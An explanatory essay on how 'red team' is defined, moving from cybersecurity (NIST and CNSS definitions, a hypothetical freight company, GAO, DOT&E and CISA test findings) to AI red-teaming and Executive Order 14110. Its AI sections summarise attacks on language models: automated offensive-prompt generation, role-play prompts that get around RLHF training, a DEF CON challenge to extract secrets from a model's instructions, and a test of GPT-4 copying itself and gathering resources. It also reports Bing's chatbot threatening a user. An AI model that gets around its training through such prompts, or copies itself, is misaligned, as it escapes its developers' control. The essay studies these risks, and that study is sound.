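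Few federal systems have to undergo such an exercise. Agencies classify a system as low-impact if a breach could do limited harm, moderate-impact if the harm could be serious, and high-impact if it could be severe or catastrophic. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains a starting set of controls for each level, with guidance on adapting it.

In myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, penetration testing is a default control only for high-impact systems, and the testers must be independent. Red-team exercises are not a default control at any of the three impact levels. Open Security Architecture also marks independent penetration testing as "High" and gives no level for red-team exercises. An agency can add the exercises when it adapts its controls, but NIST's defaults do not require them even for a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

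Some cloud services face a stricter rule. A company that wants to sell cloud computing to federal agencies usually goes through FedRAMP, a programme that assesses a service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing* page marks red-team exercises as a FedRAMP control for moderate- and high-impact services. CNSS sets the policy for classified networks because NIST's computer security work covers federal information unrelated to national security, as Kissel's report explains.

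### Three cases

Suppose Brannock offers a bug bounty, promising 500 pounds to anyone who reports a serious weakness in its customer website. Over the summer 40 strangers try, and three collect the money. The published terms authorise these people, but nobody has organised them, and they are competing with one another for the reward. They look for weaknesses that earn the reward, on one website, so Brannock does not learn whether its analysts would notice an intruder in the payroll system.

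A bug bounty is a good way to find faults in a website, but it does not create a red team under either the Committee's definition or the Homeland Security version. The strangers who take part may resemble real attackers more closely than four hired consultants do, but the resemblance is accidental, and they do not meet the requirement that the group be organised.

A surprise phishing test is harder to classify. One Monday, the head of IT and a contractor send a fake invoice to Brannock's 200 office staff. By lunchtime, 31 people have typed their passwords into a fake login page and nine have reported the email. The two senders are authorized and have a plan, they are copying a trick that real gangs use, and the recipients are doing their normal jobs. The nine reports also give some evidence of what works for the defenders.

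However, the test stops when the passwords arrive, so the company never sees the effects of a successful attack, such as what a thief could do with those passwords. Under the full definition, the test is at most one part of a red team's work, but it meets the Homeland Security definition, which doesn't require a red team to demonstrate anything. By using that definition, a company could spend much less and still tell its customers it has a red team.

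Finally, suppose four people from an outside firm spend a month hidden in Brannock's network, imitating a patient spy who wants the customer list. Only the finance director and the head of IT know. Afterward, the four show the defenders each step they took, including the two times an alarm nearly exposed them. They meet every part of the definition, and would have even if the defenders had known about them from the start. If they were Brannock's own network engineers, they would still meet the current definition, but probably not the 2006 wording, which required an independent effort.

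The four would not be a red team under the definition NIST lists if the finance director had told nobody else about the intrusion and wanted it only as grounds for sacking the head of IT. They might have the same permission, use the same tools for the same month, and leave the same traces in the network's logs, but their objective would no longer be to improve Brannock's security.

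## What does the blue team do, and does the contest improve security?

NIST's *blue team* entry gives two official meanings, both taken from the 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009. In an exercise, the blue team defends an organisation's computers against the red team. Government specialists also use the term for a group that examines a network with its owner's help and recommends repairs, with nobody playing the attacker.

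### Defenders and reviewers

A blue team typically has to defend against attacks over a significant period, in a setting that represents normal operations, and under rules that a neutral white team helps to set and monitor. A one-afternoon exercise would only show whether the analysts were alert that afternoon, while a real intruder can wait until fewer of them are working, such as on a bank holiday.

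Locked Shields, an annual exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn since 2010, meets these conditions only in part. National blue teams defend simulated infrastructure against a professional red team. In 2022, 24 blue teams took part, averaging 50 experts each, and Finland won for its situation reports as well as its defence. The exercise tests the experts' skill, but it can't show whether a Finnish power company would notice an intruder on its own network.

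A reviewing blue team looks for weaknesses in a working network and tells the owner how to reduce them. CNSS describes the team's customers as needing an "independent technical review". It dropped independence from its definition of a red team in 2010, so its glossary now mentions independence for this kind of blue team but not for red teams. A company that advertises "a blue team" might mean its own security analysts or outside consultants brought in for a short review, so a customer should ask which it means.

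### Why the review comes first

According to the glossary, a reviewing blue team often works before a red team arrives, so that the network is "as secure as possible" when the attack begins. This is mainly because red teams have little time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that testers look for the easiest or most effective way in and do not identify every vulnerability an adversary could exploit. If Brannock Freight fails to update a server, the red team will use it. The company will then have paid four specialists to find what a cheap scan would have listed, and it will learn nothing about the harder routes because nobody had to try them.

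The drawback is that a company may prepare specially for the test. Before some military exercises, the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), openly arranges events that help defenders fine-tune their sensors and responses. That is sensible for training, but the exercise then measures defenders who have just rehearsed. A company that wants to know how it would do under normal conditions should leave a few months between the review and the attack.

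Sometimes it is better to hire a red team first, because managers who have ignored repeated lists of missing updates may change their minds when the red team shows them payroll records it took from their own systems.

### From agreement to retest

A year after the payroll test, Brannock's board wants to know whether a gang could stop the lorries and demand a ransom. The dispatch system, which was off limits last time, is now the target.

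In March, two consultants spend a week with the company's network engineer and list 46 weaknesses. By early May the company has fixed 38 of them, and the finance director has finally paid for a second check at every login. Each of the other eight has a named owner and a deadline.

The finance director and the red team then sign the rules of engagement. The attackers have three weeks to open the route sheet of a fictitious lorry. They may enter the live dispatch system but may not change anything. After opening the sheet, they may stay connected so that the company can learn how long its staff take to disconnect them. The finance director and the network engineer act as the white team, and either can halt the test if it delays a real delivery. Nobody tells the head of IT about the test, as he or she is one of the defenders this time.

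At 09:40 on a Tuesday, a route planner uses his phone to approve a login request he did not make. The attackers already have his password, so his approval lets them in. The monitoring software flags the unfamiliar location within minutes, but an analyst does not read the alert until 14:10. She rings the planner and realises what has happened. She wants to disconnect his computer, but he needs it to send out the evening lorries, and the company has never decided who can overrule him. She emails the head of IT, who is visiting a depot. At 16:30 the attackers open the dummy route sheet.

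The head of IT replies the next morning, and at 11:00 the analyst changes the planner's password. A new password does not necessarily end a session that is already open, and the attackers stay connected, although everybody assumes the problem is solved. At 15:00 on Friday, the analyst notices that the planner's account is in use while the planner is at the dentist, and closes every session.

A list of weaknesses from this test would have three entries: a planner approved a request he had not made, the dispatch system accepts any planner's login from anywhere, and sessions stay open after a password change. Brannock should fix all three. But the list would leave out that the analyst knew about the intrusion two hours and 20 minutes before the attackers reached their goal and had no authority to stop them. It would also leave out that the company wrongly believed for two days that the attackers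 had gone.

On the following Monday, the attackers and defenders meet. The attackers repeat each step while the analyst watches her screen, and she writes an alert for the one step that left no trace. They also work out how to close all of a user's sessions at once, and try it. The finance director gives the analyst on duty written authority to disconnect any office computer without asking.

The red team returns in September, unannounced and with the same goal. It picks a different planner and a different trick because everyone in the office has now heard about the phone.

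| | May test | September retest |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Tuesday, 09:40 | Wednesday, 10:15 |
| Detection | 4 hours 30 minutes after entry | 25 minutes after entry |
| Dummy route sheet opened | 6 hours 50 minutes after entry | Never |
| Eviction | 77 hours 20 minutes after entry | 50 minutes after entry |

These times are better evidence of improvement than a shorter list of weaknesses would be, but they come from only one retest. The analyst on duty that Wednesday may have been quicker than her colleagues. The attackers also didn't get far enough to test the dispatch system again, so Brannock still doesn't know whether its repairs there would withstand an attack.

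### Purple teams

Brannock's Monday session is an example of purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work openly together. The name comes from mixing red and blue. A purple team may be a permanent group, but it is often just the two existing teams in one room.

The main advantage of purple teaming is speed. Randy Resnick led the Pentagon's work on "zero trust", which means designing networks on the assumption that intruders are already inside. According to *TechNet Cyber 2025 What You Missed*, the software reseller Carahsoft's notes on a 2025 conference, he said that programmes that attack first and repair afterwards often take nine months or more to get to the repairs, while purple teams could make them during the attack. Resnick was describing his own programme, and the notes contain no data, but the delay is plausible because a report has to pass through several offices before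 anyone changes a setting.

Defenders who are already watching for an attack can't find out whether they would otherwise have noticed it. CISA therefore starts its SILENTSHIELD assessments with a long, unannounced simulation of a foreign government's hackers and measures how long they could stay on the network. The team then works directly with the defenders and administrators on what it found, with particular attention to hunting for unknown threats (CISA, 2024).

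### What testers found in American weapons

GAO's auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests conducted on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017, mostly on weapons still in development. They also interviewed testers, NSA officials and the managers of nine weapons programmes, chosen to cover every military service. Findings from nine hand-picked programmes can't be generalised to all American weapons. GAO also withheld the names of the weapons and usually wrote of "one" test report or "multiple" test reports, so readers can't tell how common each failure was.

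The individual failures are still striking. Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access.

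A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password is not a useful measure, since a determined adversary could spend months or years trying. This is a fair objection to the nine-second figure, but not to measuring how long defenders take to notice an intruder, because an adversary who spends months on an attack also gives defenders months to notice it.

The defenders in these tests often noticed nothing. One attacking team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed although it was deliberately "noisy". In one case the detection software identified the attack, but its warning light was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Operators of another system did not suspect an attack when testers rebooted it to imitate one, because unexplained crashes were normal.

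Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure. Some cited the security controls they had installed, and others dismissed the tests as unrealistic because the testers had received inside information about the design. NSA officials and the test organisations replied that this information makes up for limits on time and money that real adversaries do not face. They had the better argument, because one team had only 41 hours with the system it was testing, and another was not allowed to attack the contractor's network on which the weapon relied.

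### Findings that nobody fixed

GAO's review shows that a competent test can leave a weapon system almost unchanged. In one test, the team found that the programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team took control again through the same vulnerabilities. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed contractor error. Another team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier testers had reported. The repair rate of one in 20 is for a single weapon system, not the whole department.

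The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) examined the same problem from the red teams' side. Its *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) checked whether the department's red teams and the organisations they had tested had corrected the problems identified in a 2013 audit of the teams. Oversight.gov, a site that collects inspectors general's reports, lists four of the follow-up audit's recommendations as open. In one, DoD OIG told the head of US Southern Command to rank every unrepaired vulnerability from red-team reports by risk, act immediately on the most dangerous, and put any that the command could not repair at once into an approved plan with milestones.

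Brannock did roughly this with its eight leftover weaknesses, and it is basic management. The auditors probably would not have recommended it to a command that was already doing it. Even if a recommendation is still open, however, the command may have made repairs that the inspector general has not yet accepted.

The backlog extended beyond red-team findings. In August 2020, DoD OIG counted 459 open cybersecurity recommendations across the department, some dating from 2011. Auditors made these recommendations, so the count doesn't measure what share of red-team findings the department fixes.

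### CISA's public reports

CISA tests civilian agencies and the companies that run essential services, and it occasionally publishes the results. In 2022 its red team spread across several sites of a large organisation that CISA (2023) described as having a "mature cyber posture". But CISA reported that login prompts requiring a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and that the team ran out of time before it could break into another. A red-team report can therefore show that a particular defence worked, which the Committee's definition also requires.

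A federal agency did worse in 2023. CISA's team got in through a web server with a known, unpatched vulnerability, and separately through phishing emails. Nobody noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. Among other failings, the agency did not analyse its security alerts every day.

Another test shows that security testing can itself create a risk. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* says that an organisation that runs critical infrastructure asked for the test. The red team got in through a web shell (a hidden means of controlling a server) left over from another firm's earlier security assessment, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a notice from the group through which American water utilities share warnings. Rules of engagement should therefore require testers to remove their tools, and someone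 other than the testers should check that they have.

The August 2026 report is the most informative of these because CISA had tested two organisations, a government body and a water utility, at the same time. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) described the methods as nearly identical. Bennet's *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (2026) reported that both organisations had asked for the test.

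The red team got into both organizations with deceptive emails. At the water utility, three people clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated the three computers after two, 10 and 20 minutes, according to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026). At the government body, nobody noticed the attackers, who reached every sensitive system they targeted and read the security staff's emails to check whether they had been detected.

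The government body's detection software had raised alerts. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes staff who faced thousands of false alarms, many of them marked as more serious than the real ones. When staff eventually examined some alerts that the red team had caused, they could not work out who owned the system involved or what it was for, so they recorded a false alarm. The organisation also had several security centres that could not see one another's data, and no written procedure for escalating problems. A scan for missing updates would not have found these weaknesses.

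The water utility was much better at noticing attackers trying to get in than at stopping them once they were inside, so the pass it gets in Starks's headline is a little generous. After the defenders had shut the attackers out, the utility's "trusted agents", the few employees who knew about the test, gave the red team access to a computer so that it could continue as if it had not been shut out. Testers call this an "assumed breach". From there the team took full control of the utility's network too, although the defenders caught it again when it reached a machine that led towards the equipment for running the plant. Neither organisation had a procedure for cancelling stolen login tokens, which keep a user signed in.

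### Is the defence getting better?

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has the longest run of public evidence on this question. In the 2018 fiscal year, one Army red team took part in more than 200 events. It usually met its objectives, but DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* recorded a growing number of cases in which it needed more time, which suggests the defenders were improving. However, the federal news site ExecutiveGov quoted findings from the same year that adversaries kept discovering new ways around the defenders' fixes. It also reported a gap between the Pentagon's red teams and advanced opponents.

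A red team also takes longer when it is short of people. In its report for the 2022 fiscal year, DOT&E described persistent shortages of staff and resources that limited its ability to test against teams imitating foreign governments. A slower attack suggests better defenses only if the attackers are as capable as they were the year before, and the public reports give little help in judging that. DOT&E also thought that even a partial move to zero trust could help if well-trained, experienced defenders supported it.

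The latest report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers whole weapon systems. DOT&E judged whether 12 of them would survive the threats they might face in combat, including physical attack. It found that six would, two partly would and four would not. The shortfalls were mainly vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable.

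The rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of better security. If each system still had a 30% chance of passing, six or more of the 12 would pass about one time in eight by luck. The 12 were also different weapons from the earlier ones, and the rating covers more than computers. DOT&E considered only 16 of the 26 test programmes it assessed that year fully adequate. The limitations it listed included networks that cyber testers were not allowed to touch.

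### Attacks that never happened

This evidence gives some confidence that competent red teams usually get in and that organisations often don't fix the flaws those teams find. It more tentatively suggests that trained people with the authority to act can shut an intruder out quickly, as they did at the water utility.

No one knows how many real attacks red teams have prevented. When Brannock teaches its analysts to close stolen sessions, that may stop a gang next year, or no gang may ever try. The comparison of two organisations in CISA's 2026 report shows that one had better defenders than the other, but the published accounts do not establish whether earlier exercises were the reason. Organisations that ask for a test probably also differ from those that don't, perhaps because they already take security seriously or have just had a scare.

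CISA could find out whether red-team exercises improve detection by running a randomised trial. If more organisations applied than it could test in a year, it could test a randomly chosen half, then test all of them the following year with the same methods and compare how quickly each group noticed the attack. Counting prevented attacks would be much harder because it would require many more organisations, several years and honest reports of real intrusions.

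Public evidence is becoming scarcer. CISA has published few red-team reports since 2023. In 2025, after contractors including members of its red team left, the agency denied that it had laid off the team. In July 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported a GAO finding that staff cuts meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", including in their ability to survive an attack. The following month, the Pentagon stopped publishing its test office's reports and defended cuts to the office as a way to save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, now keeps copies of the old reports, which it says have become far harder for the public to find.

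## How did AI developers take up the term?

Between 2018 and 2023, "red team" gained a second meaning in AI. Researchers first proposed using red teams to find security weaknesses in AI systems, much as the NSA's team had done on the Pentagon's networks. After research on language models in 2022, the term also covered attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful text, even if nobody was imitating an attacker.

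### Borrowing from cybersecurity

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered how criminals and repressive governments might exploit AI. They recommended that AI researchers adopt methods from fields with more experience of such problems, including computer security. They wanted AI developers to use red teaming extensively to find "security vulnerabilities and safety issues", especially in critical systems.

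Their red team is close to the Committee's. Security experts or members of an organisation attack its systems and practices to help improve its security, within limits that prevent lasting damage. But they made the blue team "optional", whereas the Committee expects a red team to show what works for the defenders. Adding "safety issues" was the more important change in the long run, because a system can be unsafe even when nobody is attacking it.

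Brundage and colleagues thought red teaming was especially suitable for adversarial machine learning and for the use of AI to break into computers or defend them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to make a trained system fail, such as a photograph altered so that a program misidentifies it. Many theoretical papers described such weaknesses, but systematic testing of AI systems in use had only just begun.

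An appendix lists open questions, including whether a red team could find most of the serious vulnerabilities or there were too many ways to attack, who should run the exercises and what would motivate them, and how developers could share what they learned without teaching attackers. The first question already had a discouraging answer in cybersecurity, where Karger and Schell had argued in 1974 that a tiger team cannot prove a system has no weaknesses. The appendix also raises the question of how to get organisations to act on the lessons. Later that year, GAO reported on the weapons programme that had fixed one of 20 vulnerabilities.

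Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018 and describes it as a group of specialists from several disciplines who think like attackers and probe AI systems for failures. The team's early public work was mostly for security staff. In 2020 it released Counterfit, a tool that automates security tests of AI systems, and worked with the research organisation MITRE and others on a framework to help analysts detect and respond to attacks on AI. This work kept the NIST definition's focus on adversaries and its aim of improving security, but concentrated more on AI systems than on an enterprise's whole defence.

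*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave developers another reason to have a red team. The paper aimed to let outsiders check companies' claims about the safety of their AI. Knowing that a company had a red team might give them more reason to believe those claims, provided the team used effective methods and the company could show that it did. Brannock Freight's red team worked only for Brannock, but an AI developer's red team would also help to persuade regulators and customers. That tempts companies to advertise a red team without giving it much to do.

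The 2020 definition is looser than the Committee's. It describes a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, "often" made by dedicated teams that try to think and work like attackers. The word "often" means that neither the team nor the attacker's mindset is strictly necessary. Because the target can be a single technical system, a developer can red-team a model that nobody has used yet. The definition doesn't mention defenders or an operational environment.

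Brundage and colleagues also proposed a community of AI red-teaming professionals from different organisations, partly so that small developers could share the cost. Trade secrets were an obstacle. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, could gain a lot by pooling what they knew, but they were also competitors. Brundage and colleagues warned that testers who all worked the same way might create a false sense of security.

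### One language model tests another

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The users did this by sending it messages, without breaking into Microsoft's computers.

Researchers began to use "red teaming" to mean searching for prompts (the text a user enters) that lead to harmful replies. At first they mostly relied on people to write the prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to automate the work. They had one language model write questions for a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A classifier then estimated whether each reply was offensive.

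They began by asking the first model for ordinary questions that one person might ask another. It wrote 500,000, and the classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, more than 18,000, as offensive. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, to make the questions more effective. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Because it kept repeating one approach, it explored far fewer kinds of failure, which a developer who looked only at the success rate would miss.

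The method revealed problems besides bad language. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. It sometimes gave out real telephone numbers, including those of suicide helplines, in the wrong context. Some failures had an obvious fix; for example, one offensive joke appeared 546 times in the training data, so the developers could remove it before training the next model.

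These counts depend on the classifier, and Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed one could miss whole categories of harm. For example, a hate speech classifier will not detect false medical advice. The researchers recommended using the method in addition to human testing.

Much of the Committee's definition is missing here. A program wrote the questions instead of a group of people. Few of the questions sounded like an adversary's, since only 2.3% of those in the first batch were themselves offensive and most were questions that a friendly stranger might ask. The aim was still to improve the system, and the researchers compared their position with that of real attackers, who need to succeed only once. A developer's own testers, however, can see the training data, ask as many questions as their computers allow, and start before the product is released.

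Some AI developers called fixing a model's failures before release "blue teaming". This is closer to ordinary product testing than to the work of either kind of blue team that NIST defines.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Later in 2022, the AI company Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study that kept people as the attackers. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2018 report, were among its authors. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States through websites for casual online work and asked them to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly. After each message, the workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

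The workers did not know which model they were attacking. They faced four versions, each in three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters). The researchers trained a separate "preference model" on the workers' choices to score how harmless a reply was.

| Version | How it worked | Harmlessness score in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one sample conversation before replying | Little change |
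| Prompted | Saw 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | Little change, and little better than plain |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies, of which the preference model picked the two least harmful | Little change, but good at every size |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Learned to write replies that the preference model scored highly | Clear improvement, equal to rejection sampling at the largest size |

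The last row shows the study's best-known finding, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger. But the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any version. The score that improved came from a preference model, and some improvement was to be expected because RLHF had trained the assistant to score well with a preference model. The rejection-sampling models resisted attack best overall, but Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often did so by being evasive, which can make a chatbot harmless without making it useful.

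The workers' ratings were not very reliable either. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and judged whether the attack had worked. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Brannock's red team had clearly succeeded when it opened a dummy payroll record, but it is much harder to agree on whether a chatbot's reply was bad enough to count as a success. Researchers were still working on this problem in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

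Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. Nearly half were against the largest prompted model, because the researchers needed those conversations to train the preference model. The release was unusual because companies have good reasons to hide embarrassing failures, and tiger teams had seldom been able to publish their results. The researchers recognised that somebody could use the data to train a more harmful model, but judged that releasing it would do more good than harm.

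The collection has some large gaps. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a template because they were paid by the task. None of the attacks asked for malicious code. In informal tests among themselves, the researchers found that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character could get around its training, but the released data contained no attacks of that type. They also could not be sure that a worker who got bomb-making instructions knew enough to tell whether the instructions would work.

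As in the definition, Anthropic's attackers were people with permission to attack, and the aim was improvement, since Anthropic used the conversations to build safer versions of the assistant. But there was no threat model, and the workers chose their own topics and did not have to imitate anyone in particular. They also worked separately, like the strangers who looked for faults in Brannock's website for a reward, so they were probably not "organized" in the Committee's sense. No defenders were on duty, and the target was an assistant rather than a company.

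### Outside experts and GPT-4

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts who could judge dangerous answers to test GPT-4, which it released the following March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, puts their number at more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably affected which risks they noticed.

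Some of the experts examined whether GPT-4 could help someone obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. However, its answers were often too vague to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. The experts did not estimate how likely anyone was to try. Others found that the model could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

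The weapons experts were asking whether a customer could use OpenAI's product to harm somebody else, whereas Brannock hired a red team because a thief might harm Brannock. The experts did have a threat model of sorts, a person without scientific training who wants a weapon, but they were not testing OpenAI's own defences.

OpenAI used the 2020 definition word for word, and admitted in a footnote that its use of "red team" could cause confusion. It distinguished attacks on its own organisation from "stress testing" and "boundary testing", which look for unusual cases where a model might do harm. It said it was working towards clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept "red team" for simplicity and because its collaborators were used to it. OpenAI's later *GPT-4o System Card* still uses the term, and reports work with more than 100 external red teamers.

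The outside experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and versions with unfinished safeguards, so their findings do not exactly describe what the public received. Testing early is reasonable if the purpose is to find problems in time to fix them, but the results are less useful to a customer who wants to know how safe the finished product is.

Dozens of Microsoft's security and "responsible AI" specialists spent hundreds of hours testing Bing's chat feature, which was built on GPT-4, before its release. By August 2023 Microsoft was calling AI red teaming an "umbrella term" that covered stereotypes and the glorification of violence as well as security. Its testers imitated ordinary users as well as malicious ones, because a chatbot can give harmful answers to people who mean no harm. They also had to repeat prompts, since a language model may respond differently each time.

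Despite hundreds of hours of work by testers, the new Bing produced a threat to one user and a declaration of love to another within days of its launch in February 2023. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. DeepMind's study had already found that offensive replies tended to become more common as a hostile conversation went on. The testers may have missed the problem or underestimated it.

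The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, made the broad meaning explicit. It defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition, which omits the adversary and the group of people in NIST's.

### A public contest at DEF CON

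In August 2023, 2,244 people tested language models at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced its support for the event in May. Two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, organised it with the conference's AI Village, a community of hackers and researchers interested in AI. Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. The participants included experienced hackers, but also community college students who had never done anything similar.

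Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and earned points for completing any of 21 challenges. One challenge was to extract a credit card number hidden in the model's instructions, which resembles an ordinary attack on confidential data. Others were to make the model get arithmetic wrong, invent a fact about a political event or produce a discriminatory statement. Participants did not know which company's model they were using.

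The organisers published a report in 2024 on more than 17,000 conversations and released data from the contest. They concealed which model had given each reply. That probably made it easier for companies to take part, but customers could not use the results to choose between the models.

The companies had authorised the attacks and could use the results to improve their models, but the event otherwise had little in common with the Committee's red team. Thousands of people competed for points rather than working as a team, and 50 minutes was too short to imitate a patient adversary. Models can also make arithmetic errors without an adversary. The contest's advantage was variety, because 2,244 participants would think of things that four consultants would not.

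### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July, three weeks before the conference, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. The first was to internal and external red-teaming of models or systems, covering misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. The companies agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models that could copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. They also promised to draw on independent experts.

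This restored some of the independence that the Committee had cut from its definition in 2010. Microsoft also promised that all its high-risk AI systems would undergo independent red teaming before deployment. But the shared commitments did not specify how independent the outsiders had to be, how long they should have, or what a company must do if they found something serious. A company could plausibly claim to have kept its word after hiring two academics for a week.

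The promise also applied only to generative models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. This excluded existing models and weaker new ones, even if they were widely used. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. The companies did not define "red-teaming", but President Joe Biden's executive order supplied a definition three months later.

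## How did US agencies redefine the term for AI?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined "AI red-teaming" for federal policy. The order defined it as a kind of test, whereas the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) had defined a red team as a group of people who imitate an adversary. NIST and CISA then published their own definitions. These AI definitions differ on who should do the testing and which harms matter, but none requires the testers to imitate an adversary.

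### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often in a "controlled environment" and with the help of AI developers. Under this definition, dedicated red teams "most often" do the work, using adversarial methods to find problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

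The opening of the order's definition is very close to the 2020 definition by Brundage and colleagues, which OpenAI had already used for GPT-4. The 2020 definition also covered flaws in a plan or an organisation, while the order covers only AI systems. That is still a large class, because the order counts any software, hardware, application or tool that runs even partly on AI, which would include Brannock Freight's parcel chatbot.

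Because the order's definition includes the words "most often", adversarial methods are usual in AI red-teaming but not required. Suppose Brannock invites six customers to spend an afternoon with the chatbot, gives each a list of tasks and asks them to write down every wrong answer. The exercise fits the order's definition because it is structured, looks for flaws and has the chatbot's developers in the room. Under the Committee's definition, it is only a user trial because nobody is simulating an attack.

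The examples also widen what counts as a finding. It is a limitation if the chatbot can't read an address written in Polish, and a discriminatory output if it is ruder to customers with foreign names. Neither involves an intruder, and the NSA team that attacked the Pentagon in 1997 would have had no reason to report either.

The Committee wants a red team to show what works for the defenders in an operational environment. The order's "controlled environment" is nearly the opposite, and sounds more like the laboratory setting that NIST's catalogue of controls associates with penetration testing. The change makes sense because a developer testing whether an unreleased model can help somebody make a nerve agent has no operational environment yet, and should not create one for the test.

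The order's definition of AI red-teaming does not mention defenders, and finding flaws is the only aim it states. A company can therefore meet the definition without fixing any of the flaws it finds.

### The argument over the wider meaning

Biden included discrimination because, according to the order's policy section, irresponsibly deployed AI systems have "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". The same section calls for testing to ensure that systems work as intended and resist misuse. Because the administration wanted one programme of tests to cover discrimination, malfunction and misuse, a definition restricted to security was of little use to it.

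There are also practical reasons for the wider meaning. Under a definition that required an adversary, failures like those of the early Bing chatbot would have been somebody else's responsibility, or nobody's. The industry had already changed how it used the term. If the order, issued three months after the White House commitments of July 2023, had returned to the Committee's definition, it would have excluded most of what the companies called red-teaming.

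The best objection is that a red team looks for the worst thing a system will do, while discrimination often appears only in averages. If Brannock used a program to sort job applications, a red team might provoke one shocking comment about an applicant. It could easily miss that the program ranked everyone from a certain postcode slightly lower, which would take hundreds of matched applications to detect. A company that relied on the red team could truthfully report that it had tested for discrimination and still know very little about whether its program discriminated.

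Others thought the definition was too vague to guide anyone. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Professor Heidari welcomed the mention of a specific way to assess risk in such an important document, but argued that significant questions remained about what red-teaming involves and how to do it effectively. The university's own paraphrase of the order illustrates the problem by describing testing "using adversarial methods" as if these were always necessary, although the order had softened that requirement.

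### What developers had to report

The order told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. It did not directly require anyone to red-team a model. Models with safeguards against misuse still counted as dual-use. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

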